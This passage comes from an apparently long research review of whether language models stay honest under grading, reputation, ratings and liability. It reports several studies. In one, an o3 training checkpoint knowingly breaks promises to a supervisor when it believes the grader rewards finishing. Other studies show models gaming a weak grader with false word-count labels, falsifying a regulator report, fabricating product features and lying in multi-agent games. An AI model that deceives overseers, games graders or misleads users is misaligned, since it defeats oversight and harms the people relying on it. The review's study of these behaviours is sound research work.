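Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding job that gave it an incentive to break the promise.

| | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leaders would consider a broken commitment a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests, called its own plan "explicit deception", and went ahead with it.

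The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report to a regulator. It also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Over four checkpoints, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders. Its choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little, which suggests that later checkpoints weren't just better at absorbing the documents.

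This evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and it doesn't show how the released o3 behaved after safety training. Training on the documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers didn't intend. Still, a gap between 87 and 9 percent is hard to explain if the model's behavior didn't depend on the grader.

The late checkpoint thus showed something like the foresight that deterrence requires, but Højmark and colleagues don't establish why it followed the grader. It might have sought approval for its own sake, which resembles the wish to look honest that people showed when they reported die rolls. Or it might have wanted to avoid changes to its weights, which would be closer to fear of punishment.

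### Honesty that nobody scores

Feng and colleagues studied what happens to honesty when the grader doesn't score it. They took a small model that already tended to admit when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle and trained it 20 times with the same method, rewarding only correct solutions.

The 20 resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures. Ten of them admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten less often. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change the outcome of training. In the most extreme test, ten runs that continued from the same halfway point ended with admission rates between 11 and 88 percent.

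A meaningless habit was just as unstable. When the training examples included the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for its use, some later models never wrote it and others wrote it 90 percent of the time. When the examples tied the phrase to a marker in the question, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. So the drift doesn't seem to be specific to honesty. Without a clear rule or a reward, luck partly determined whether a behavior survived.

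An extra penalty for moving away from the starting model roughly halved the variation in admissions, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles. Larger models in the same study also varied widely, while some other model families varied much less, so developers can't assume that every model varies this much. To find out whether theirs does, they would have to train it several times, which is expensive.

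Honesty is harder to maintain when the grader rewards dishonesty. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for breaking some of the rules. In one experiment, the grader rewarded answers to harmful requests that were phrased in a particular way.

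After 60 rounds, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests, compared with 60 percent for the models that had learned the constitution. After 120 rounds there was little difference between them. The constitution models retained their rules but began to produce arguments that the rules didn't apply. For example, one described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Such arguments appeared in the reasoning before 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model.

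Some effects of the earlier training did last. After this experiment, the original model lied more on a separate test of honesty, while the constitution models lied barely more than before. The grader had rewarded harmful answers rather than lies in general, so this may show only that honesty lasts when the reward doesn't directly oppose it. The experiment used a single fairly small model and deliberately artificial rewards. It made little difference whether the constitution gave reasons for its rules.

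### Paying for a confession

People often hide what they have done because admitting it would bring a penalty. A developer can remove this motive for a model by scoring its admission separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer, listing what it was supposed to do and reporting whether it did it. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the main answer's score.

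Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained. They argue that it can work even if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests, so cheating scores better than honest work. Even if the model could also fool the confession grader half of the time, an honest confession would score better than a false one as long as the grader accepted honest confessions more than half of the time. A model that has just cheated can usually show how it did it, which makes an honest confession easy to check.

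In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak grader for the model's main answers and its confessions. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader, which counted badly, often accepted these labels. As training went on, the main answers followed the instructions less often while appearing to follow them more. The confessions improved until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

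In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. The share of violations it didn't confess was higher, because in many cases it had nothing to confess. If it had misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, it would have left 8.8 percent of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to confusion, such as not noticing a mistake.

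The method makes dishonesty easier to discover but doesn't prevent it. The shop's customer would still read "sixty days" in the main answer, and would benefit only if the shop or the developer asked for a confession and acted on it. A neighbor who apologizes risks further loss, whereas a model's confession is useful because training doesn't penalize the admission.

Rewarding admissions can also encourage false ones. Hochberg models a developer that rewards an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, checks some of the reports, and gives no reward for those that prove false. If the reward is 0.6 and the developer checks half of the reports, the agent receives an average of 0.57 for reporting a task that is 90 percent likely to be impossible, and 0.33 for one that is only 10 percent likely to be. Without checks, it would receive 0.6 for either report.

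### Something like conscience

A person with a conscience dislikes lying even when nobody will find out. The counterpart in a model would be a tendency to be honest regardless of what it believes about graders. This tendency would still count if training produced it, since evolution and upbringing may have produced the human conscience.

Some training methods already include a rough equivalent of a lying cost. Cundy and Gleave's extra penalty grows as the model's answers move away from those of its starting version. If that version was honest, a lie reduces the total score whether or not the detector catches it. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.4 for each lie, lying would raise the model's expected score only if the grader caught fewer than 20 percent of falsehoods, instead of 40 percent. The penalty might help to create something like a conscience, but it isn't one itself, because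 it applies only during training and would preserve a dishonest starting model's habits just as well.

A model that merely expects a grade could do as well on graded tests as one with something like a conscience, so Højmark and colleagues' method is more informative. A model with something like a conscience should break few promises whatever it believes about the grader. The late o3 checkpoint failed this test badly. The early checkpoint was less sensitive to the grader but still broke its promise at least 24 percent of the time in both conditions, so indifference to the grader isn't enough to pass.

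Telling a model that nobody is watching is a weaker test, since the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognized the choice between grader and user as a test and sided with the user because they thought evaluators would prefer it. Training a model to believe that nobody is watching avoids some of this problem, but future models may notice that somebody has altered their beliefs.

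Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which pushing the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. Researchers could do the same while a model answers questions that tempt it to lie. If it stayed honest, its honesty would be less likely to depend on expecting a grade. If it began to lie, they would need to check that its other abilities were intact, because the intervention might have damaged something else.

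If a model starts lying because training rewards it, that is weaker evidence against a conscience than it may seem. People with a conscience also lie if they stand to gain enough. Training also goes further than a bribe, because it changes the weights that made the model honest, while a bribe gives a person a reason to act against his conscience. Khursheed and colleagues' results show how long trained rules last when training rewards breaking them, but not what the model would have done if somebody had merely offered it something for breaking them.

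## Do language-model agents keep their word in repeated games?

A model with fixed weights can still respond to its reputation if its prompt includes a record of past conduct. Researchers test this with games in which language-model agents announce their plans, act in private, and score points that depend on everyone's choices. In some of these experiments, the agents meet again and can read who kept their word.

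Someone can break their word without lying. A neighbor who promises to help on Saturday and then falls ill has broken his word, but he lied only if he already planned to stay home when he promised.

### Promises that the models never made

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether models keep their word when there is no next round. They gave nine models the rules of six games for three to five players. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, with rates from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

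They sorted the broken promises by who would gain if the other players did as they had announced.

| Kind | Model's own score | Group's outcome | Example | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | Announces staying home, then goes to a bar that still has room | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | Announces the cheap dish, then orders the expensive one on a shared bill | 38.4% |
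| Altruistic | No higher | Better | Announces the expensive dish, then orders the cheap one | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | Announces a modest catch, then takes so many fish that the lake collapses | 19.3% |

The models took most of their chances to gain without hurting the group, but well under half of their chances to gain in ways that hurt it.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the models only read a sentence saying they had made a promise and never made one themselves. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But a model that could choose its announcement might simply announce what it meant to do.

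Some of the rates of promise-breaking match what a player would get by ignoring the announcement. In the restaurant game, each player scores more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do. The assigned announcement was the cheap dish half the time, so a model that always ordered the expensive one would break half its promises. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke exactly half. In another game, players could put zero to five tokens into a shared pool. A model that always gave nothing would break five promises in six, or 83 percent, and both models broke promises at that rate. Qwen3-30B kept every promise about the pool.

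Players were told to maximize the payout, and nobody would remember a broken promise, so a selfish player had no reason to keep one. The experiment is a useful baseline for behavior without sanctions, but it can't show whether a model would lie about its intentions.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 grade the reasons that models gave for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of these reasons showed little or no sign that the model knew it was breaking its word. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed without mentioning it.

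### Announcements that the agents chose

In a second study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let agents make their own announcements in the same six games. Groups of five played ten rounds, each with four steps:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it plans to do and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their actions in turn, seeing the announcements before theirs.
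3. Each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its action.
4. Everyone sees what the others announced, did and earned. Each agent gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment, and these notes go into its planning prompt for the next round.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model. Each figure covers 20 repetitions of the ten rounds.

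| Game | What each player chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish on a shared bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to give up $1 so that nobody loses $5 | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
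| Public Goods | How many tokens to put into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | How hard to work when the reward depends on whoever works least | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link but broke most of those it made in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

Across all the games, agents had privately planned to break about four in five of the announcements they later broke. The share was 93 percent for Llama, 74 percent for Claude and 65 percent for GPT-5.2. These planned breaks look like lies, because the agent wrote privately that it would announce one thing and do another, and then did so. The rest look more like changes of mind. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned to break less than 5 percent of the announcements it broke.

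Shi and colleagues warn that an agent's written plan may not reveal what produced its choice. The design may also have encouraged planned lies, because the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, implying that the two could differ. The agent then saw its plan again just before acting, so it may have followed the plan partly because it had just read it.

The rate of broken announcements followed four patterns over the ten rounds. In some groups it stayed high throughout, and for GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma it never fell below 90 percent. In others it fell quickly once the agents saw the results. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6 percent did in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent did in each later round. In Weakest Link the decline was slower, with Llama falling from 72 percent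 to 10 by the last round. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 percent to 33. Llama's rate in the same game dropped from 98 percent to 41 after one round and then climbed back to 70.

Agents can become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In Public Goods, both GPT-5.2 and Claude agents broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. The average score in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.03 in the last round, so its agents were contributing almost nothing and mostly saying so in advance. Claude averaged 6.07, so its agents were contributing a little over two of their five tokens.

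### Opposite results from the same rate of broken promises

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all their announcements, but the Llama agents earned about 50 percent more.

The expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and adds $8 to the bill, while the cheap one is worth $5 and adds $2. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each gains $3, compared with $2 if they all order the expensive one. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets $5 more value and pays only a fifth of the extra $6, so she gains $3.80 while the other four lose $1.20 each.

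The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned $2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and averaged $2.99. Their announcements were just as false, but everyone was better off than if the agents had ordered what they announced.

The trust scores didn't reflect this difference. GPT-5.2 agents gave each other an average of 1.2 out of 5, and Llama agents gave 1.1. Both averages are close to the lowest score, which meant that the other agent would definitely "defect/lie". People would probably be more forgiving. In Lachmann and colleagues' example, a car buyer probably won't mind if the dealer understates the car's fuel economy.

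The threat of retaliation could in principle have made it worthwhile for the GPT-5.2 agents to announce the cheap dish and then order it. A diner who cheats gains $3.80 once, but loses $1 in every later round if the others respond by always ordering the expensive dish. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if she expects at least four more rounds. But the instructions never mentioned further rounds, so the agents could only guess from the notes on earlier rounds that the game might continue. Each agent also saw the scores it had given but not those it had received, so it couldn't see its own reputation fall.

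### Different models at the same table

Shi and colleagues also had different models play together. When a single Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, Llama averaged $0.82 a round and the GPT-5.2 agents averaged $2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama averaged $0.02 and the Claude agents averaged $2.62. These gaps were present from the first round through the tenth. They were wider when Llama announced last, so hearing the other announcements first didn't protect it.

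The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. When the others announce that they will order the cheap dish, Llama orders it and then has to help pay for the expensive dishes they order instead.

The evidence for this is mixed. If the other four always ordered the expensive dish, the earnings imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude. But in all-Llama groups it ordered the cheap dish almost every time, even though the others kept announcing the expensive one. An agent that took announcements as binding would be unlikely to do that. In the one-shot study, an older Llama model also chose the cheap dish in nine of the ten scenarios with five diners. Perhaps Llama models tend to order the cheap dish anyway, and adjust only partly when others take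 advantage of them.

The researchers also measured how often an agent's order matched another agent's announcement. When Llama announced first, its orders matched GPT-5.2's announcements 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2's own orders matched them 43 percent of the time, as the explanation predicts. The reverse happened with Claude, whose announcements matched Llama's orders 55 percent of the time and Claude's own orders 80 percent of the time. A better test would change what the other agents announce without changing what they order.

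Claude and GPT-5.2 treated each other more evenly. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust scores eventually rose from about 1.3 to 4. But they still ordered the expensive dish and earned $2 each.

An unreliable speaker can be useful to a listener who knows how it is unreliable. In the El Farol Bar game, Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home. One Claude agent playing with four of them distrusted them, giving them trust scores close to 1, and averaged $7.40 a round. An agent earns $10 for going when the bar is nearly empty, so the Claude agent must have gone about three-quarters of the time. Its distrust didn't punish the Llama agents, who earned almost nothing with or without it.

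### Turning the record on and off

These ten-round games always included a record, so they can't show what difference it made. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compared games with and without one. Twenty agents, all running on gpt-5-mini, built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource, and everybody lost if the resource ran out. Each turn, an agent could attack one neighbor and tell its neighbors whom, if anyone, it would attack next. In some runs, agents also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbor had been.

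The record of neighbors' truthfulness left the agents' overall rate of false declarations about the same, but a few words in the prompt telling them they were allowed to lie raised it from 44 to 65 percent.

The record did make agents less likely to promise peace and then attack. Such lies were rare, at only about 0.4 to 2 percent of declarations. Most false declarations were empty threats or named the wrong target. One possible reason the record reduced false promises of peace is that an agent whose promises are credible may get left alone, whereas honesty about an attack mainly helps the victim, who can prepare for it.

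Bhandary and colleagues counted any mismatch between a declaration and the next turn's action as a lie. They didn't ask the agents for their private plans, so their figures also count changes of mind as lies. For example, an agent might sincerely declare an attack on a weak neighbor, then call it off because the neighbor has since armed itself.

Runs with a record also ended with more of the shared resource intact. The share left rose from 40 to 54 percent when the instructions didn't mention lying, and from 46 to 61 percent when they allowed it. More of the agents survived too. But greater honesty can't easily explain this, since the lie rate hardly changed, and neither did the number of attacks. The extra information may have led agents to use the resource differently for some other reason. (The researchers had also falsely told the agents that they could restore it.)

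The comparison also changes two things at once, because each agent learns about its neighbors while they learn about it. An experiment could isolate deterrence by showing an agent's record to its neighbors, telling the agent that they have seen it, and not showing the agent their records.

### Agents with more or less trust to lose

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, come closer to varying reputation alone. They gave a language model the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent reports high or low confidence, and the user then either delegates the task or does it herself. She sees how well the agent does only if she delegates. They varied how honest and able the user thought the agent was, and how much weight the agent should give to the present fee compared with later ones.

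They also told the model its true chance of success, so it couldn't overstate its confidence by mistake. It still claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it was likely to fail.

For example, suppose a finished task is worth $10 to a user, doing it herself takes $6 worth of effort, and the agent charges $2. She should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60 percent. The agent has a 90 percent chance on easy tasks and a 30 percent chance on hard ones, and two-thirds of tasks are hard. If it claims high confidence on all easy tasks and 56 percent of hard ones, a task for which it claims high confidence has only a 58 percent chance of success. The user would do better to stop delegating, and she and the agent would both lose the benefit of the easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's reporting destroys 68 percent of the possible gains from delegation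 in their setup.

The model overstated its confidence more when later fees mattered less. Theory predicts this change when the model's reputation is fragile, but the model also made it when its reputation was secure. It bluffed less than theory predicts where bluffing was safe, and seems to have underestimated how much trust it could lose without consequence. This is evidence that the model is somewhat sensitive to reputation, though not enough to keep it honest.

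### Records of what agents did

Other experiments keep a record of actions instead of promises. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In one-off games, all the models defected every time.

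They then tried four ways of making cooperation worthwhile. Agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, change partners and read each new partner's history, let a mediator choose for them, or sign a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. Repeated games continued after each round with a fixed probability, so nobody knew which round would be the last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 now and can lose 1 in each later round, so cooperation can be worthwhile if the probability of continuing is at least one-half.

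Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation from repetition fell drastically when agents faced varying co-players. A contract may be more reliable because it changes the reward for the current action, so an agent doesn't have to predict how others will treat it later. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which higher-scoring models became more common, cooperation under these arrangements increased, so the agents that scored highest were often the cooperative ones.

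A bad record can also lead to exclusion. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents repeatedly played Avalon, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. They kept notes on one another from game to game, and those with good reputations got onto 46 percent more teams. But lying is part of the game for players with secret roles, and the agents allowed for this in their notes, describing the same player as "straightforward" in a good role and "subtle" in an evil one. A player could therefore lie when its role required it without becoming known as a liar.

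### Points in a prompt

The experiments differ in how fully they meet the conditions for a reputational sanction. An experiment can give agents the information they would need to respond to their reputation, but it cannot guarantee that they will respond.

| Experiment | Tracking: do others keep a record? | Sensitivity: can the agent know this? | Loss: can a bad record cost it points? |
|---|---|---|---|
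| One-shot promises | No | No | No |
| Ten rounds of announcements | Yes, as trust scores and comments | Only by inference, since it never sees its own scores | Only if others change how they play |
| Sustainability game with a record | Yes, as a summary of truthfulness | Probably, since it sees its neighbors' records | Only if neighbors treat it worse |
| Confidence reports | Yes, as the user's opinion | Yes | Yes, in later fees |
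| Social dilemmas with changing partners | Yes, as a history of past games | Yes | Only if later partners retaliate |
| Repeated Avalon | Yes, as notes from earlier games | Probably, since it keeps such notes itself | Yes, in places on teams |

The last column is about points, which exist only as text that the model reads. A model that finishes with −$1.80 has the same weights as before, and its next game can start with an empty record. Losing points would meet Butlin and Viebahn's condition of loss only if the model cared about them, and these experiments can't show that it does. It may pursue points only because it is instructed to.

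The instructions also limit what the broken promises reveal about the models. In both studies, Shi and colleagues told agents to maximize their payout and didn't ask them to keep their word. Someone who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work, and a model may likewise treat these prompts as games in which misleading others is allowed. Running the same games with an added instruction to be honest would show how much of the deception depends on that assumption. The results are still relevant to companies that use agents to buy and sell, since a company may well tell its agent to maximize profit, and lost points would then correspond to money the company loses.

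## Do ratings, complaints and liability make language-model sellers honest?

In the repeated games, agents announced what they would do, and everyone soon saw whether they had done it. A seller, by contrast, is tempted to mislead because it knows things about its goods or costs that the buyer may never find out. Researchers have tested language models as sellers, both with no penalty for misleading buyers and with ratings, deposits or a duty to fix the buyer's problem.

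### Haggling with nothing to lose

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tuna. Each agent had a limit: the lowest price the seller could accept or the highest the buyer could pay. The buyer's limit was always higher, so both could gain from a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer offered at least what the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

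In some trials only one agent knew both limits, and the other had to guess from a range. GPT-5.2 then read the conversation and scored the informed agent's honesty about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against its own interest.

| Model (playing both sides) | Honesty of informed seller | Honesty of informed buyer | Informed seller's share of the gains | Informed buyer's share of the gains |
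|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 1.23 | 42% | 35% |

In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice described $1.95 as a fair price.

Agents didn't profit from misleading the other side. Theory predicts that the informed agent, which knows the other's price limit, will get most of the gains, but it got less than half in every case. Uninformed agents opened with extreme prices, beyond the other's limit in about two-thirds of trials, while informed agents opened more gently and conceded more. When the researchers let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices, informed sellers did better than when they could also send messages.

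The low scores don't show that these models would lie about the rice itself. People often hide their limits when they haggle, and few would call that fraud. The scores also depend on the judge. A second model, GLM 5.2, found outright lies more often, though the two judges ranked the experiments almost identically.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own gains. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained it as a seller. One trained seller got untrained buyers to pay more, on average, than the goods were worth to them. No agent remembered earlier deals, so no model, trained or untrained, had a reputation to protect.

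### Sellers that invent features

A false claim about a product usually does more harm than a bluff about price. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models compete with other sellers by writing listings for products from real brand catalogs. Each seller saw only part of its product's record. If it added a claim, such as "waterproof" or "organic", that the full record didn't support, the researchers counted the claim as fabricated.

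The sellers were told to include only features that their products had. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 percent of the claims they added were still unsupported by the record.

However, the researchers gave the sellers conflicting instructions. In one version, they told the sellers that their only objective was to beat competitors. In another, they said that a seller would lose the sale if it left out any feature a top competitor listed, and added "Ignore generic disclaimers." A model could reasonably have taken that last instruction to mean that it should ignore the request for honesty.

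Rewording the request didn't help much. Yang and colleagues tried a polite version, a strict rule, an appeal to ethics and a checklist, among others, but a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a lower rating worked best. When the sellers were also told to beat competitors, this warning lowered the fabrication rate to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rate stayed at 81 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 72 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

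Lying also attracted buyers. When the same four models acted as shoppers and compared an honest listing with one that had a single invented feature, Gemma chose the false listing 80 percent of the time and the others chose it at least 95 percent of the time. This choice may be reasonable, because a shopper who can't check either listing has little reason to prefer the one with fewer features.

### Turning complaints into a rating

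A marketplace can't check every claim, but it can count complaints. These are an unreliable guide, because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the complaint rate D was

D = aH + e(1 − H),

plus random noise. H is the harm from false claims, roughly the share of buyers they mislead. The chance that a misled buyer complains is a, and the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake is e. The marketplace sees only D.

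Each seller has a rating r between 0 and 1, which appears as zero to five stars and affects how many buyers it gets. After each round, the rating changes as follows:

new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The ρ term lets a low rating recover gradually. The last term penalizes sellers only for complaints above τ, the rate the marketplace allows. The overall severity is c, and λ makes the penalty steeper for highly rated sellers.

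In the simulation, about 5 percent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, the marketplace forgave complaint rates of up to 7.5 percent, and λ was about 3.6. An honest seller with a 5 percent complaint rate would therefore keep its five stars. If another five-star seller misled 40 percent of its buyers and half of those complained, its complaint rate would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 23 percent, which is 15.5 points above the forgiven rate. With c at 0.5, its rating would fall by 0.5 × 4.6 × 0.155, or about 36 percent, to 3.2 stars.

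The forgiven margin protects honest sellers from false alarms. In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales with the margin, 89 percent without it, and between 91 and 96 percent under four other rating rules. A marketplace can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as enough sellers are nearly honest.

Highly rated sellers face a steeper penalty because buyers presumably trust them more and check their claims less, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints. Setting λ to 3.6 means assuming that misled buyers complain 4.6 times as often about a seller with no stars as about one with five. The penalty for each complaint above the margin is then 4.6 times as large for the five-star seller. Without this adjustment, the most trusted sellers could lie at the least risk, like the well-regarded health agency that could issue false warnings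 at little risk. But the marketplace can't work out the right λ from complaints alone because it doesn't know who was misled. Yang and colleagues assumed a value and suggest using audits to estimate it.

A careful liar can exploit the margin. If half of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead about 5.6 percent of all buyers without exceeding a 7.5 percent complaint rate. When Yang and colleagues told models to lie just enough to stay within the margin, without telling them how large it was, the models lied too much and their ratings fell sharply. A program written to find the best level of lying would probably do better.

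### A falling rating was not enough

Yang and colleagues compared sellers whose lies lowered their ratings with sellers whose ratings never fell, to find out whether the penalty made sellers more honest or only reduced their sales. Some sellers also got a short note. One version appeared after a seller's rating fell and said that the seller's last change was hurting the rating, followed by the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." The placebo note was about as long and appeared in the same rounds, but it was about organizing the listing and didn't mention ratings, sales or honesty.

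| Can lies lower the rating? | Extra note | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point for comparison |
| No | Placebo | Within about 4 percentage points of the starting point |
| Yes | Placebo | Almost no further change |
| Yes | Note about the loss | Fell by 17 to 62 percentage points |

The reduction in the last row is relative to sellers that got the placebo and couldn't lose their ratings. It was 57 points for Gemma and 62 for Llama, the two open models, 17 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 34 for Gemini. For these figures, the note stayed in the prompt after the seller's rating first fell and included an instruction not to bring the change back. When the note appeared only in rounds right after a fall, sellers became more honest, recovered their ratings, and started fabricating again.

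The third row is the most informative about sanctions. These sellers could see their star ratings and knew that their sales depended on them, but they fabricated about as much as before even as both fell. The marketplace tracked them and a bad record reduced their sales, so the missing condition was sensitivity. Lower ratings can still protect buyers in such a case by steering them away from dishonest sellers.

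Explaining the rating rule wasn't enough either. In another test, researchers told sellers every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower rating and fewer buyers. The models often wrote that they should drop a claim because it had hurt their rating, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50 percent. With the note about the loss, the rate fell to between 6 and 31 percent.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. The note never mentions honesty, but it includes an instruction to reverse the last change, and a model that simply followed instructions would do so regardless of sales. The placebo lacks that instruction, so it rules out a general effect of reflection but not an effect of following the instruction. The researchers could have tested this by giving the same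 note to sellers whose ratings hadn't fallen, or by reporting the loss without saying what to do about it.

### Experts whose customers can't judge the work

Complaints help less with credence goods such as medical treatment. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for such goods, with GPT-5.1 playing both experts and consumers.

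Each market had four experts and four consumers. A consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. The consumer gained 10 minus the price if the treatment worked, and lost the price if it didn't. She could also stay out of the market and get 1.6. Experts posted their prices in advance, but could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

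When the agents met only once and no rule limited the experts, the market nearly always collapsed. Experts without an assigned goal always planned to give the cheap treatment at the high price. They also set their prices too high, and no consumers came.

Liability brought all the consumers back. In this simulation, liability meant that experts had to fix the problem, though they could still overcharge, and those without a goal did. Because the rule made under-treatment impossible instead of penalizing it afterwards, the result shows the value of a guarantee that always works, but can't show whether the risk of losing a lawsuit would make a model behave better.

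Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without liability. In some, consumers could recognize an expert who had treated them before. Erlei and Meub compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on people.

| Experts | Under-treated: unrecognizable | Under-treated: recognizable | Overcharged: unrecognizable | Overcharged: recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
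| GPT-5.1, no assigned goal | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize both sides' total payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

People under-treated and overcharged somewhat less when customers could recognize them. The effect on GPT-5.1 was inconsistent. Without an assigned goal, it under-treated less often but overcharged more when customers could recognize it.

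The consumers did little to make honesty worthwhile, because they chose experts mainly by price. When consumers could recognize self-interested experts, they paid an average of 4.1. A consumer who always gets the cheap treatment has a 50% chance of gaining 10, so at that price she gains 5 − 4.1 = 0.9 on average. She would have earned 1.6 by staying away, but most consumers kept going to the experts. The agents also knew which round was the last, so in theory even alert consumers couldn't have kept selfish experts honest.

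Assigned goals mattered much more than recognition. A single sentence telling experts to value fairness or the total payoff nearly eliminated under-treatment. But experts told to value fairness gave the expensive treatment for about a quarter of small problems, and those told to maximize the total payoff charged so little that they lost money. A business would be unlikely to keep either instruction unless someone covered the losses.

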